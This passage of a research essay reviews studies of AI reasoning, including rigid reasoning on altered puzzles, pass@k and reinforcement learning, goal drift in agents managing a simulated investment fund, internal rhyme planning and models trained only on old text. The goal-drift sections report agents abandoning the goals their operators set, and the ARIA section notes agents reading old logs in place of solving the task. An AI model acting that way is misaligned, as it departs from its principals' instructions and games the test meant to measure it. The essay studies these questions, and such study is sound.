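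Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, wrote 164 problems to provoke this kind of mistake. Each is based on a well-known maths problem or puzzle, with a condition changed so that the usual solution no longer works. One uses the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, in which a pair of rabbits and their descendants multiply in a famous sequence. Here the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. One model rejected this reading as too trivial to be intended, interpreted the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and worked out the famous sequence anyway. Another problem stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but a model treated the statement as a typing error.

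Longer reasoning often made this worse. Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace, solved 37.2% of the altered puzzles with a trace and 67.7% without one. It had usually understood the question, since about 96% of its traces took the puzzle's conditions into account early on. Reasoning didn't lower every model's score. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same with or without it, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B beat the ordinary model it was built from.

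Shortening a model's reasoning does not solve this problem, because it makes the model worse at standard questions. When Jang and colleagues limited Qwen3-32B to about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, its score on altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its score on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. The model needed long reasoning to carry out the standard methods, but long reasoning also led it to use those methods where they did not apply.

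More recent models make a similar mistake in their first choice of approach. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) used riddles such as the one about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and rides out on Friday, which is the name of his horse. They also wrote a version of each riddle without the trick, so that the cowboy leaves on Monday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the versions without a trick. For 100 people, the figures were 50.5% and 80.5%.

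Memorisation explains part of this. Models could complete some of the riddles almost word for word from the first 40% of the text. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the version without the trick. We would expect this if the models were retrieving an answer because the question resembled a riddle they had memorised, as in the altered surgeon riddle that *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* describes. However, the models answered with their reasoning modes off and gave only a one-sentence explanation, so they had little chance to notice and change a poor first choice.

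### Does reinforcement learning create new strategies?

Even when a model does change to a better strategy, researchers disagree about where that strategy came from. DeepSeek attributed it to reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the base model could already produce every line of reasoning they found in the trained model, and that training makes the good ones more likely but loses some others.

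The dispute depends on a measure called pass@k. A model makes $k$ separate attempts at a problem and passes if at least one of them is right. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and a model's score on a test is the average over the problems. With $k = 1$, this is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, it estimates how many problems the model can solve at all, however rarely.

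Yue and colleagues found, across several families of models, that reinforcement learning can narrow the range of problems a model can solve even as it improves the model's score on a single attempt. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model has a 5% chance of solving either one on each attempt. Training raises its chance on the first problem to 90% but reduces its chance on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% on average and the base model 5%. If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the base model scores 51% with 14 attempts and the trained model 50%. With 256 attempts, the base model scores almost 100%, while the trained model is still at 50%.

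There is good reason to expect such a result because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model has no reward to learn from if all its attempts at a problem are wrong. But the range of problems a model can solve may grow in stages. Training on easier problems could make certain steps more reliable, until the model can sometimes solve a harder problem that needs several of those steps.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a modified training method can push models past the apparent limit. The researchers used repeated attempts to find problems near or beyond the limit of a base model's ability. They gave the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, then used reinforcement learning to strengthen what it had learned. Scores rose for both one attempt and 256 attempts, with base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.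 This shows that training can extend a base model's range, but it only partly answers Yue and colleagues, because the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher.

A high pass@k is also weak evidence that a base model "has" a strategy. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. Unless researchers also read the working, they can mistake lucky guesses for rare insight. Even a correct solution is little use if a model finds it once in 256 attempts and the user can't tell which attempt was correct. If any solution with a chance above zero counts as already present, hardly anything could count as new, and the same problem arises with a template that can hold any program.

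The dispute is about what training adds, not what a model does during a task. Outsiders can't settle it for the leading commercial models because the companies don't release the base versions needed for the comparison.

### What caused the answer?

A reasoning trace may not record how the model reached its answer. The answer might be fixed in the model's activations early on, before the model writes the steps that lead to it, much as people sometimes find reasons for a choice they have already made. A trace could therefore describe a change of strategy that never occurred in the model's underlying computation.

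One test is to remove a step from a model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies it to a medical question about a man whose ears begin to ring after chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Claude Opus answered in two steps and GPT-5.4 in five, both correctly. Removing any single step didn't change either answer, so the paper classes all of them as decorative. That conclusion is a little hasty, because a capable model can fill in a missing step, and here it could probably recall the drug responsible without any written reasoning. The test would be more informative on problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

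To show that a model revised its strategy because of evidence, researchers would have to change the evidence. In the shop puzzle, they could stop the model just before it gives up its search, edit the earlier totals so that some are no longer multiples of 3, and let it continue. If the model still abandons the search at the same point, the pattern in the totals was not the reason. Inserting errors into OLMo-3's solutions is a simple version of this test, for slips rather than strategies.

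A separate experiment would show whether the revision helped. Starting from the same unfinished trace $h$, researchers could make the model continue its old approach in some runs and change to the new one in others. The benefit of changing is then

$$P(\text{right} \mid h, \text{change}) - P(\text{right} \mid h, \text{continue}).$$

All the runs share the same problem and earlier mistakes, so neither could explain the difference between them. The penalty on words that signal a switch comes close to this experiment, but it discourages good and bad switches alike. Outsiders can run such experiments on open models, whereas OpenAI, for example, keeps much of its models' reasoning private.

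The evidence from traces also lags behind the newest models. Kou and colleagues include recent open models such as Qwen3.8-27B, but for those they only measure accuracy and count the word "wait". For the strongest models of late 2026, games provide more direct evidence, because the harness records what the system observed before it changed its approach. In the letter-string game, GPT-6 Astra switched from testing hypotheses about position to testing a different kind of hypothesis, about counting, although the harness was designed to show the model its failed predictions.

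## Do AI systems set their own goals?

In the letter-string game, GPT-6 Astra switched from one kind of hypothesis to another but kept the aim the test had given it. A system can be very inventive in pursuing goals that all come from someone else. There is good evidence that AI systems can keep to given goals, work out unstated ones and choose sub-goals, but much less evidence that they set goals of their own. Most behavior that looks like setting their own goals has a simpler explanation.

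### When a system departs from its instructions

One natural place to look for self-set goals is where an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a long task by taking actions, stops following its instructions. Researchers call a gradual departure of this kind goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The model's standing instructions gave it one goal, such as maximising profit. News stories and emails then made the case for a conflicting goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, without ever telling the model to switch. The researchers worked out $\phi$, the share of the available budget that went into stocks suited to the given goal, with and without this pressure:

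$$\text{drift} = \phi_{\text{no pressure}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}}.$$

If a model put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without the messages and 60% with them, its drift was 0.2.

The four models tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding that this was the model's only goal reduced drift in all four models. In the hardest setting, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

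The models drifted towards whichever goal the messages favoured, whether profit or low emissions. A model with a fixed goal of its own would drift towards that goal in both cases. The drift away from profit was larger, which may reflect some leaning from training, but the models mostly took their goals from their surroundings.

Newer models resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in charge of the same fund and found almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. They then let the older GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds and had a newer model take over with that history in its context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the original goal. Continuing a pattern that another model began seems like poor evidence that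 a model has set its own goal.

A model may also depart from a goal because it misinterprets the goal. GPT-5 mini followed the profit goal imperfectly until the researchers rewrote the instructions to clarify that the whole budget, including the stocks it already held, had to serve that goal.

A model may also pursue a sub-goal for too long. Both studies tested this by making one goal temporary. In one version, the fund had to keep emissions low until it passed a threshold, then switch to maximising profit. A model that went on favouring low emissions for their own sake after that would have adopted a sub-goal as a goal in itself. Arike and colleagues found that drift grew with the length of the temporary phase. The newer models consistently recognised when the phase was over, but some still did not adjust fully. In the hardest version, where the models inherited GPT-4o mini's history, most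 put their new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the green ones the fund already held. A model that had adopted low emissions as a goal in itself would presumably have put the new money into green stocks too, so this looks more like an incomplete adjustment than a new goal.

Neither study found a departure from the task that only a new goal could explain. The same alternative explanations are possible when an agent oversteps its task in real use, where investigators usually can't compare the run with a matching one that lacked the pressure.

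### Working out what counts as winning

Unfamiliar games provide the clearest evidence that AI systems can infer a goal. Players of ARC-AGI-3 are never told what wins a level, yet Astra finished nearly all of the unpublished levels. It could hardly have reached that many winning positions by accident. The agent in Twin also usually guessed the goal correctly at the first attempt on the levels it completed.

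A system can also infer a goal that nobody has. The model that let the infertile rabbits breed misread what the user was asking and answered a different question. One sentence of clarification would probably have corrected the mistake, although an observer might think the system had replaced the user's goal with its own.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In its games, Astra wrote sub-goals in its notes, such as extending one mechanism and then shortening another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for a sub-goal inside the network instead. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one token at a time could improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could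 pick the last word first and write towards it.

To find out which, the researchers built an approximate copy of the network that is easier to interpret. It represents the network's activations as "features", each of which tends to become active for one recognisable idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, it wrote a line suited to "habit" instead, with different words leading up to the rhyme. When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", the last word changed too, but only if they did this at the line break. They also inserted the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. For a poem that began "The silver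 moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written a line about "the peaceful night", but with the "green" feature inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

The change from "rabbit" to "habit" is what we would expect of a sub-goal. The given goal was a rhyming couplet, and when one rhyme became unavailable, the model used another. The change to "green" is different because "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". The model wrote towards a word that no longer served the given goal, so the feature can steer a whole line without any check that the word is still useful. "Green" still isn't a self-set goal, because the researchers imposed it.

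Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Choosing the rhyme first is also a familiar way to write verse, so the result easily fits the template view.

Later studies of open models apply a stricter standard. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if the same internal representation helps cause both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. A model that writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant" would qualify. By this standard, some models plan in simple cases, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead when writing couplets.

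*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that when Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion weights completed couplets, changing the features for the rhyme changed the rhyme they produced. However, the words before the new rhyme did little to prepare for it. When the researchers kept those words but let the model finish the line without the change to its features, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used only couplets that the model rhymed successfully. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that similar interventions affected both the rhyme and the words before it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The two findings may be compatible, since the earlier words can change without making the new rhyme more likely.

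### Six potions and a free choice

In all these experiments, someone had set the model a task. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models choose goals when nobody tells them which to pursue.

The task is a game about alchemy with six potions. Each potion requires either two or four ingredients in a fixed order that the player has to discover. After a short practice round, the player has 144 turns. On each turn, she picks any potion, tries a recipe and learns whether it worked. Some recipes share hidden parts, so learning one can help with another. The game ends with a surprise test on all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes the player can work out from the other six.

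The human data came from 175 participants in an earlier study. Each of five models played a text version 50 times. Four were general models from 2025, and the fifth, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments.

One of the measures was how widely a player spread her choices. If $p_i$ is the share of turns spent on potion $i$, the entropy of the choices is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i,$$

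and $e^H$ can be read as the number of potions in regular use. It is 6 for a player who chooses all of them equally often and 1 for a player who only ever chooses one. The first row below converts the average entropies in this way.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potions in regular use | 5.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
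| Chose the same potion as on the last turn | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Correct recipes during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct recipes on the test of the six potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |

People generally explored, learned the recipes gradually and then practised them in rotation. GPT-5 typically found one recipe and used it repeatedly. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player would get by knowing one of the six recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stayed with one potion, usually without learning how to make it, and in every run the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern and learned nearly every recipe, although its scores varied less from run to run than people's did.

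These habits were hard to change. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step made it repeat its choices even more, but made Gemini switch potions more often than people do. Telling models to act like the human participants had little effect, and so did replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words, except that Claude learned more when it was choosing acrobatic moves. When GPT-5.4 played the game through a web page like the one people had used, it repeated its previous choice 84% of the time, even though only 27% of its recipes were correct.

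The models clearly chose differently from people, but it is less clear that people set their own goals here and models did not. Participants received nothing extra for learning recipes and didn't know about the test, so Molinaro and colleagues regard their efforts as largely intrinsically motivated. Yet students in a psychology experiment might well infer that they are supposed to learn the recipes. GPT-5 may have inferred instead that the point was to fill the flask, in which case it should repeat a recipe that works. Both would then be pursuing inferred goals. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it had little opportunity to consider what would be worth learning. And because the menu offered only six goals, the experiment does not test Misra's claim that models cannot invent their own.

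### Agents with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models in a loop without giving them a task or a set of options to choose from. Each model's last message in one cycle became input to the next. The agents could store memories and write to a human operator, but do little else. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent using o3 decided to study ant colonies. It came up with an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a chemical warning on bad routes, and wrote code to test the idea. It could not run the code, so it worked through it in its reasoning and found four bugs. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and planned a better experiment. In the other seven runs,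 the agents wrote philosophy, mostly about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy, while Grok 4 chose each of the three activities once.

Nobody had mentioned ants, so this looks more like a self-set goal than anything in the potion game. But although the prompt included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want", it also described the agent as designed for exploration and instructed it to choose what to explore. An agent that picks ants chooses its own topic, but it does so to serve a goal given in the prompt. The operator sometimes reinforced that goal, for example by telling the Gemini agent that it had to generate its own aims.

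The consistency between runs is also weaker evidence of settled interests than it seems, because all the models ran at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. With the same prompt and hardly any randomness, a model tends to start in much the same way every time. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what the agents did, and notes that none of them asked for more abilities or tried to carry on after the session.

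### Agents built to generate goals

Some researchers design agents to come up with goals. Cédric Colas and colleagues call such agents "autotelic", meaning that they define their own ends. Molinaro and colleagues describe an agent that proposes goals and receives a reward for getting closer to them. Some of these agents choose among their goals by learning progress, or how quickly they are improving. Suppose an agent's success at stacking blocks has recently risen from 20% to 50%, while its success at rolling a ball has stayed at 95% and its success at juggling has stayed at zero. It will practise stacking, because rolling is already too easy and juggling is still too hard. People may choose goals in a similar way, since Molinaro, Colas and two others had earlier concluded that learning progress drives their choices.

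The agent's designers may never have thought of stacking blocks. But the agent will stop stacking them once it stops making learning progress, so stacking is a sub-goal that serves learning progress, the goal the designers chose. As with rewards for curiosity, the designers' choice does not by itself settle whether that goal is also the agent's own.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) explores whether an ordinary language model can become an agent that sets its own goals. Its agent receives prompts and feedback from a user but sets the task it tries to solve. The paper cautiously describes its aim as behaviour that makes an agent appear to choose its own goals, even though its implementation limits what it can do.

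Other projects use a language model to judge which problems are interesting for an artificial learner to work on, assuming the model has learned what people consider worth doing. The potion game gives some reason to doubt this, at least for models that keep repeating one recipe.

### Borrowed goals

*The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, argues that people expect AI systems to have goals because every intelligent being they know evolved. Organisms that failed to survive left no descendants, so evolution organised all of an organism's abilities around survival. Training selects weights for how well they do at tasks, without regard to the system's own survival. A language model can still behave as though it had goals, because it learns from text written by people who have them. The essay calls this the "mimicry channel" and predicts that such goals will depend on context and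 be fairly easy to change.

The experiments on drift fit this description well. Models took up a goal from emails or from another model's history, and clearer instructions could remove it. However, a goal learned from others can still be one's own, as when someone takes up the violin because her friends play it. Whether a goal is the model's own depends on how firmly the model keeps it once the context changes. GPT-5.1 held firmly to its goal in the investment fund, but it had been given that goal.

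*Minds Engineered Not to Mind*, an essay Doug Smith wrote with help from Claude, defines agency as judging options by a standard and autonomy as judging the standard itself. Smith, who has a doctorate in philosophy of mind, thinks no present system sets its own ends, but he doubts that developers can keep improving agency without also producing autonomy. People want a capable assistant to tell them when they need something other than what they asked for, as a good doctor sometimes tells a patient that he needs a different procedure.

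Smith also discusses some of Anthropic's models that can end conversations with persistently abusive users. According to Smith, nobody had written the aversion to abuse as a rule, and Anthropic noticed it in tests before letting the models act on it. If that is right, the models had a preference that no instruction had given them. But the preference formed during training, possibly from human examples, so it is not evidence that a model adopts new goals during a task.

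### Can anyone measure a goal?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goals cannot be measured objectively. They criticise a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which says that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random. But if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and the measure cannot distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't.

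A more general problem is how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger, and all four descriptions predict the same path. Further experiments can separate some of them, for example by replacing the cheese with bread. The rhyme study did something similar. When "rabbit" was unavailable, the line ended in "habit", which suggests that the aim was to rhyme rather than to mention a rabbit. There will always be finer distinctions left to test, but most of them don't affect the dispute over self-set goals, which depends on whether some description of the aim fits the behaviour and goes beyond what anyone asked for.

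Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system, because different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a reason for caution about reading goals directly from weights, but it applies less to studies of activations. Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular target words and changed the ending of the line by altering them.

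They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a particular theory fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They accept that such scores can be useful in practice, and recommend observing how agents behave in realistic simulations as circumstances change.

### What would show a self-set goal

Pursuing an aim after it stops being useful does not by itself show that a system has set its own goal. Molinaro and colleagues had models play a game in which the player fills fishing nets, each with one kind of animal. Switching animals partway through a net loses the progress so far, but is sometimes worth it when a better offer comes along. People stuck with their first choice for longer than was best, and GPT-5 stuck with it for even longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each of those. This does not show that Claude had come to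 value catching a particular animal for its own sake, since it may simply have repeated its previous answer.

A better test would change one condition at a time. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent also starts renaming all the variables to follow one style.

| Why the agent renames the variables | What should make it stop |
|---|---|
| The instructions ask for it (given goal) | Removing that instruction |
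| It assumes the user wants tidy names (inferred goal) | Explaining that the user doesn't mind either way |
| Tidy names help it find the fault (sub-goal) | Telling it where the fault is |
| It is repeating a habit | Disabling the command it normally uses for renaming |
| It has adopted tidy names as an end (self-set goal) | None of these |

Cases like the fishing game make the check for habit necessary. An agent with an aim should look for another way to rename the variables, whereas one that is only repeating an action has no reason to. Giving something up for tidy names, such as time the agent needed for the repair, would be even stronger evidence of an aim.

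The experimenter should leave the agent free to continue the renaming and observe whether it does, because a well-trained agent told to stop would do so whatever its reason for renaming. Researchers would also have to start from a fresh context, since in the investment fund a history of drift was enough to make some models keep drifting.

A system could pass every part of this test with a goal it learned in training. The goal would still be self-set if the system took it up during the task without anyone asking for it. But the system would not meet Misra's challenge to invent a goal that depends on a new concept.

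## Have AI systems produced concepts that were not in their training data?

Misra's challenge about goals depends on whether an AI system can arrive at a new concept when nobody has given it one.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three ways of having a new idea. Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as poets do in a fresh comparison. Exploring means searching an established set of ideas, which she called a conceptual space, for something nobody had noticed, such as a new chess opening. Transforming changes the space itself, so that people can think things the old rules excluded. For example, when mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, they found geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees, which is impossible in Euclid's geometry.

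The template view can explain combining and exploring, because a system that uses templates can blend them and try many values in their slots. Transforming is the hardest for it to explain, because filling a template's slots never changes which slots the template has.

Transforming a conceptual space also takes more than constructing a new model. The guest who works out Lines of Action builds a new kind of model, but her concepts of lines, counting and the length of a move stay the same. Someone who gives up the idea that time is the same for everyone changes an assumption that the rest of physics relied on. An AI system could therefore construct new models, contrary to the template view, without ever transforming a conceptual space.

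### A test with a cutoff date

Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to the world. This distinction allows a test of whether a model can rediscover a known idea that was left out of its training data. In *Language models*, Misra (2025) predicts that a model trained only on physics from before 1915 would never derive Einstein's relativity, even with unlimited computation. In his view, it could refine Newton's theory and connect existing results creatively, but it could not reject absolute time and propose space-time. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked a similar question about a model whose training data stops in 1911.

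The exact year matters a great deal, because Einstein published relativity in stages.

| Training text ends in | What Einstein had already published | What the model would still have to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Nothing on relativity | Both theories |
| 1906 | Special relativity, which gives up absolute time | General relativity |
| 1911 | Also the idea that acceleration is equivalent to gravity | Gravity as curved space-time |
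| 1914 | Also a draft theory with the wrong equations | The right equations |

Misra's prediction needs a small correction, because Einstein rejected absolute time in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski proposed space-time in 1908. A model trained on all the physics from before 1915 could get both ideas from its training data. The test is fair if the model has to reach general relativity, or if its training data ends before 1905.

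### Where Einstein's axioms came from

In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a philosophical reason to expect failure. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction, which Peirce illustrated with beans. If all the beans in a bag are white and these beans come from the bag, we can deduce that they are white. If we draw many beans from the bag and all are white, we infer by induction that the rest are white too. If we find white beans on the table beside the bag, we may guess by abduction that they came from it. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising.

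Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because there was almost no error for it to correct. The only known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, which turns about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicts. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, or 538 million seconds of arc, so the theory was off by roughly one part in 12.5 million. Astronomers explained even that error by supposing that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. A system trained to reduce prediction error would probably have done something similar.

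Deduction could not have produced the theory either, since axioms are what a deduction starts from. Einstein's most important one came from a thought experiment. In Newton's theory, a falling body obeys

$$m_i\,a = m_g\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{m_g}{m_i}\,g,$$

where $m_i$ measures how hard the body is to accelerate and $m_g$ how strongly gravity pulls on it. Experiments had found the two masses equal to about one part in a billion, which is why everything falls at the same rate, but Newton's theory gave no reason for it. Einstein imagined someone in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. If she lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor comes up to meet both at once, so they seem to fall together. She cannot tell her box from one at rest on the Earth. Einstein concluded that the two situations are physically equivalent, and the coincidence disappeared.

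Zahavy concedes that a modern language model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. It might also find the mistake about weak gravitational fields that delayed Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann by two years. It could even detect that the constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, much as it detects a bug in a program. But in his view, it couldn't propose the axiom that resolves such a conflict, because it has never felt itself fall and cannot simulate the experience.

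That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Zahavy says that ARC puzzles require abduction because they give only two to five examples, too few for statistics, and no instructions to reason from. But the leading models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the first ARC test. Unless practice on similar puzzles explains their scores, models can make abductive guesses and lack at most the physical kind. Zahavy also says that an AI system would need a simulation in which it can intervene, for instance by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift. The agents in Twin already try out moves inside programs they wrote themselves, though only for grid games. And the way Einstein found his axiom doesn't show that it was the only way to find it.

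### Believing in flight before the evidence

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Felin and Holweg argue that AI is backward-looking, because it predicts from existing data, while human thought is forward-looking. In their view, people can hold a belief that the data do not yet support, which the paper calls a "data-belief asymmetry", and use it to decide which new data to collect. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight.

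The history fits their argument well. The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures. They built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 model wings, and flew in December 1903. Two months earlier, the astronomer Simon Newcomb had published a sceptical article on flying machines. If a model had been trained on everything in print by 1902, its training data would have included many failures, several learned objections and some misleading lift figures, and the most accurate summary of that material would have been that nobody was about to fly.

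This is a strong objection to relying on a system that only summarises what people have written. It is weaker against agents that run experiments, and most of those agents appeared after Felin and Holweg wrote. An agent in an unfamiliar game forms a theory and chooses a move to test it, which creates new data.

Believing something without evidence is also no achievement in itself. Inventors of perpetual motion machines have done it for centuries, and Opus 4.7 lost the game ka59 because it held on to its theory about clicking. The Wrights had a good sense of which unsupported belief was worth years of work. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) argues that AI systems lack this kind of judgement. According to the paper, a system that can search a large enough space can easily produce novel ideas, but it is hard to estimate which ones are worth pursuing. The best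 physicists rarely write down how they do this, so models have little to learn it from. Training on human approval may weaken models' judgement further by drawing them towards the consensus of a field.

### Models that have read only old books

Researchers have to train a new model on old text rather than ask a present-day model to pretend that it is 1904. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that such a prompt does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect.

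Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this on the largest scale so far in *Introducing talkie*. Their model, Talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They raise Hassabis's question about relativity but report no attempt to answer it. They tested whether models trained without any text about digital computers could learn to write Python programs. They put a few example programs in the context and gave each model 100 attempts at each problem.

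The models solved a few problems, and larger models solved slightly more. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, Talkie was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding program by changing one plus sign to a minus.

That edit is impressive for a model with no knowledge of programming, and Levine and colleagues suggest that it reflects some understanding of inverse functions. But the context supplied the rest of the program, and people were writing about ciphers long before 1931. Talkie completed a pattern it had just seen, which shows that fitting can work on tasks far from the training data, but not that Talkie formed the concept of a program.

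Levine and colleagues had difficulty keeping later knowledge out of Talkie. They filtered the text with a program that looks for phrases from later periods, but a smaller version of Talkie still contained knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the full version contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Old books may have modern introductions, and the newest programs for reading scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to judge and converse with Talkie while they trained it to chat, which brought in some modern influence.

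In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) controlled leakage more strictly. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes. To teach it to answer questions, they used example answers containing only words from an old source passage or a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

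They then asked several such models about historical events from before and after each model's cutoff. A model that can describe later events must have either seen text from after its cutoff or guessed well. In the table, an answer counts as correct if it adds accurate information, even without the right year. The last column gives scores on a multiple-choice test of school science, where guessing would earn about 25%.

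| Model | Last year of text | Earlier events described correctly | Later events described correctly | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |

The low figures for later events don't rule out leaks, because these models also recall few of the events their training text was meant to cover. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as readily as legitimate ones, a rate of 0.6% would mean that its training text covered very roughly 3% of later events. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that a library catalogue had dated by their first year of publication. A physics journal misdated in the same way could invalidate a test of whether a model can arrive at relativity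 on its own.

The models' low science scores are a bigger obstacle. GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM do little or no better than guessing on school science questions, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scores 51.6%. The test uses modern English, which puts the first two models at some disadvantage. A model this weak would fail to discover relativity whether or not the template view is right, so its failure would not test Misra's prediction.

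More text would help, but the supply is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1904 cutoff would leave even less text. By comparison, Felin and Holweg cite an estimate that the leading models of early 2024 were trained on 13 trillion tokens. According to Shalyt and colleagues, a project called Machina Mirabilis recently attempted the relativity test. They apparently don't consider it a success, because they also write that no AI system has yet invented a new framework of that kind.

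### Invented worlds and disguised discoveries

Researchers who cannot remove relativity from what a model has learned can instead test the model on a discovery that nobody has made. ARIA (2026), the British government's agency for ambitious research, puts agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules and lets them experiment. Because those rules have not been published anywhere, the test can use models of any size, including the newest. Information could still leak through old logs. When these were visible in early runs, agents sometimes looked through previous attempts instead of working out the rules afresh.

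*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) instead takes landmark discoveries, removes the technical vocabulary and presents them as puzzles. This prevents a model from finding the answer by its name, but the model can still recognise the idea.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing a model on a discovery too recent to be in its training data and checking whether it starts to generate the right questions. This would measure whether the model can identify what needs explaining, which the other two tests mostly leave out because their designers have already decided it.

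### What the results of 2026 added

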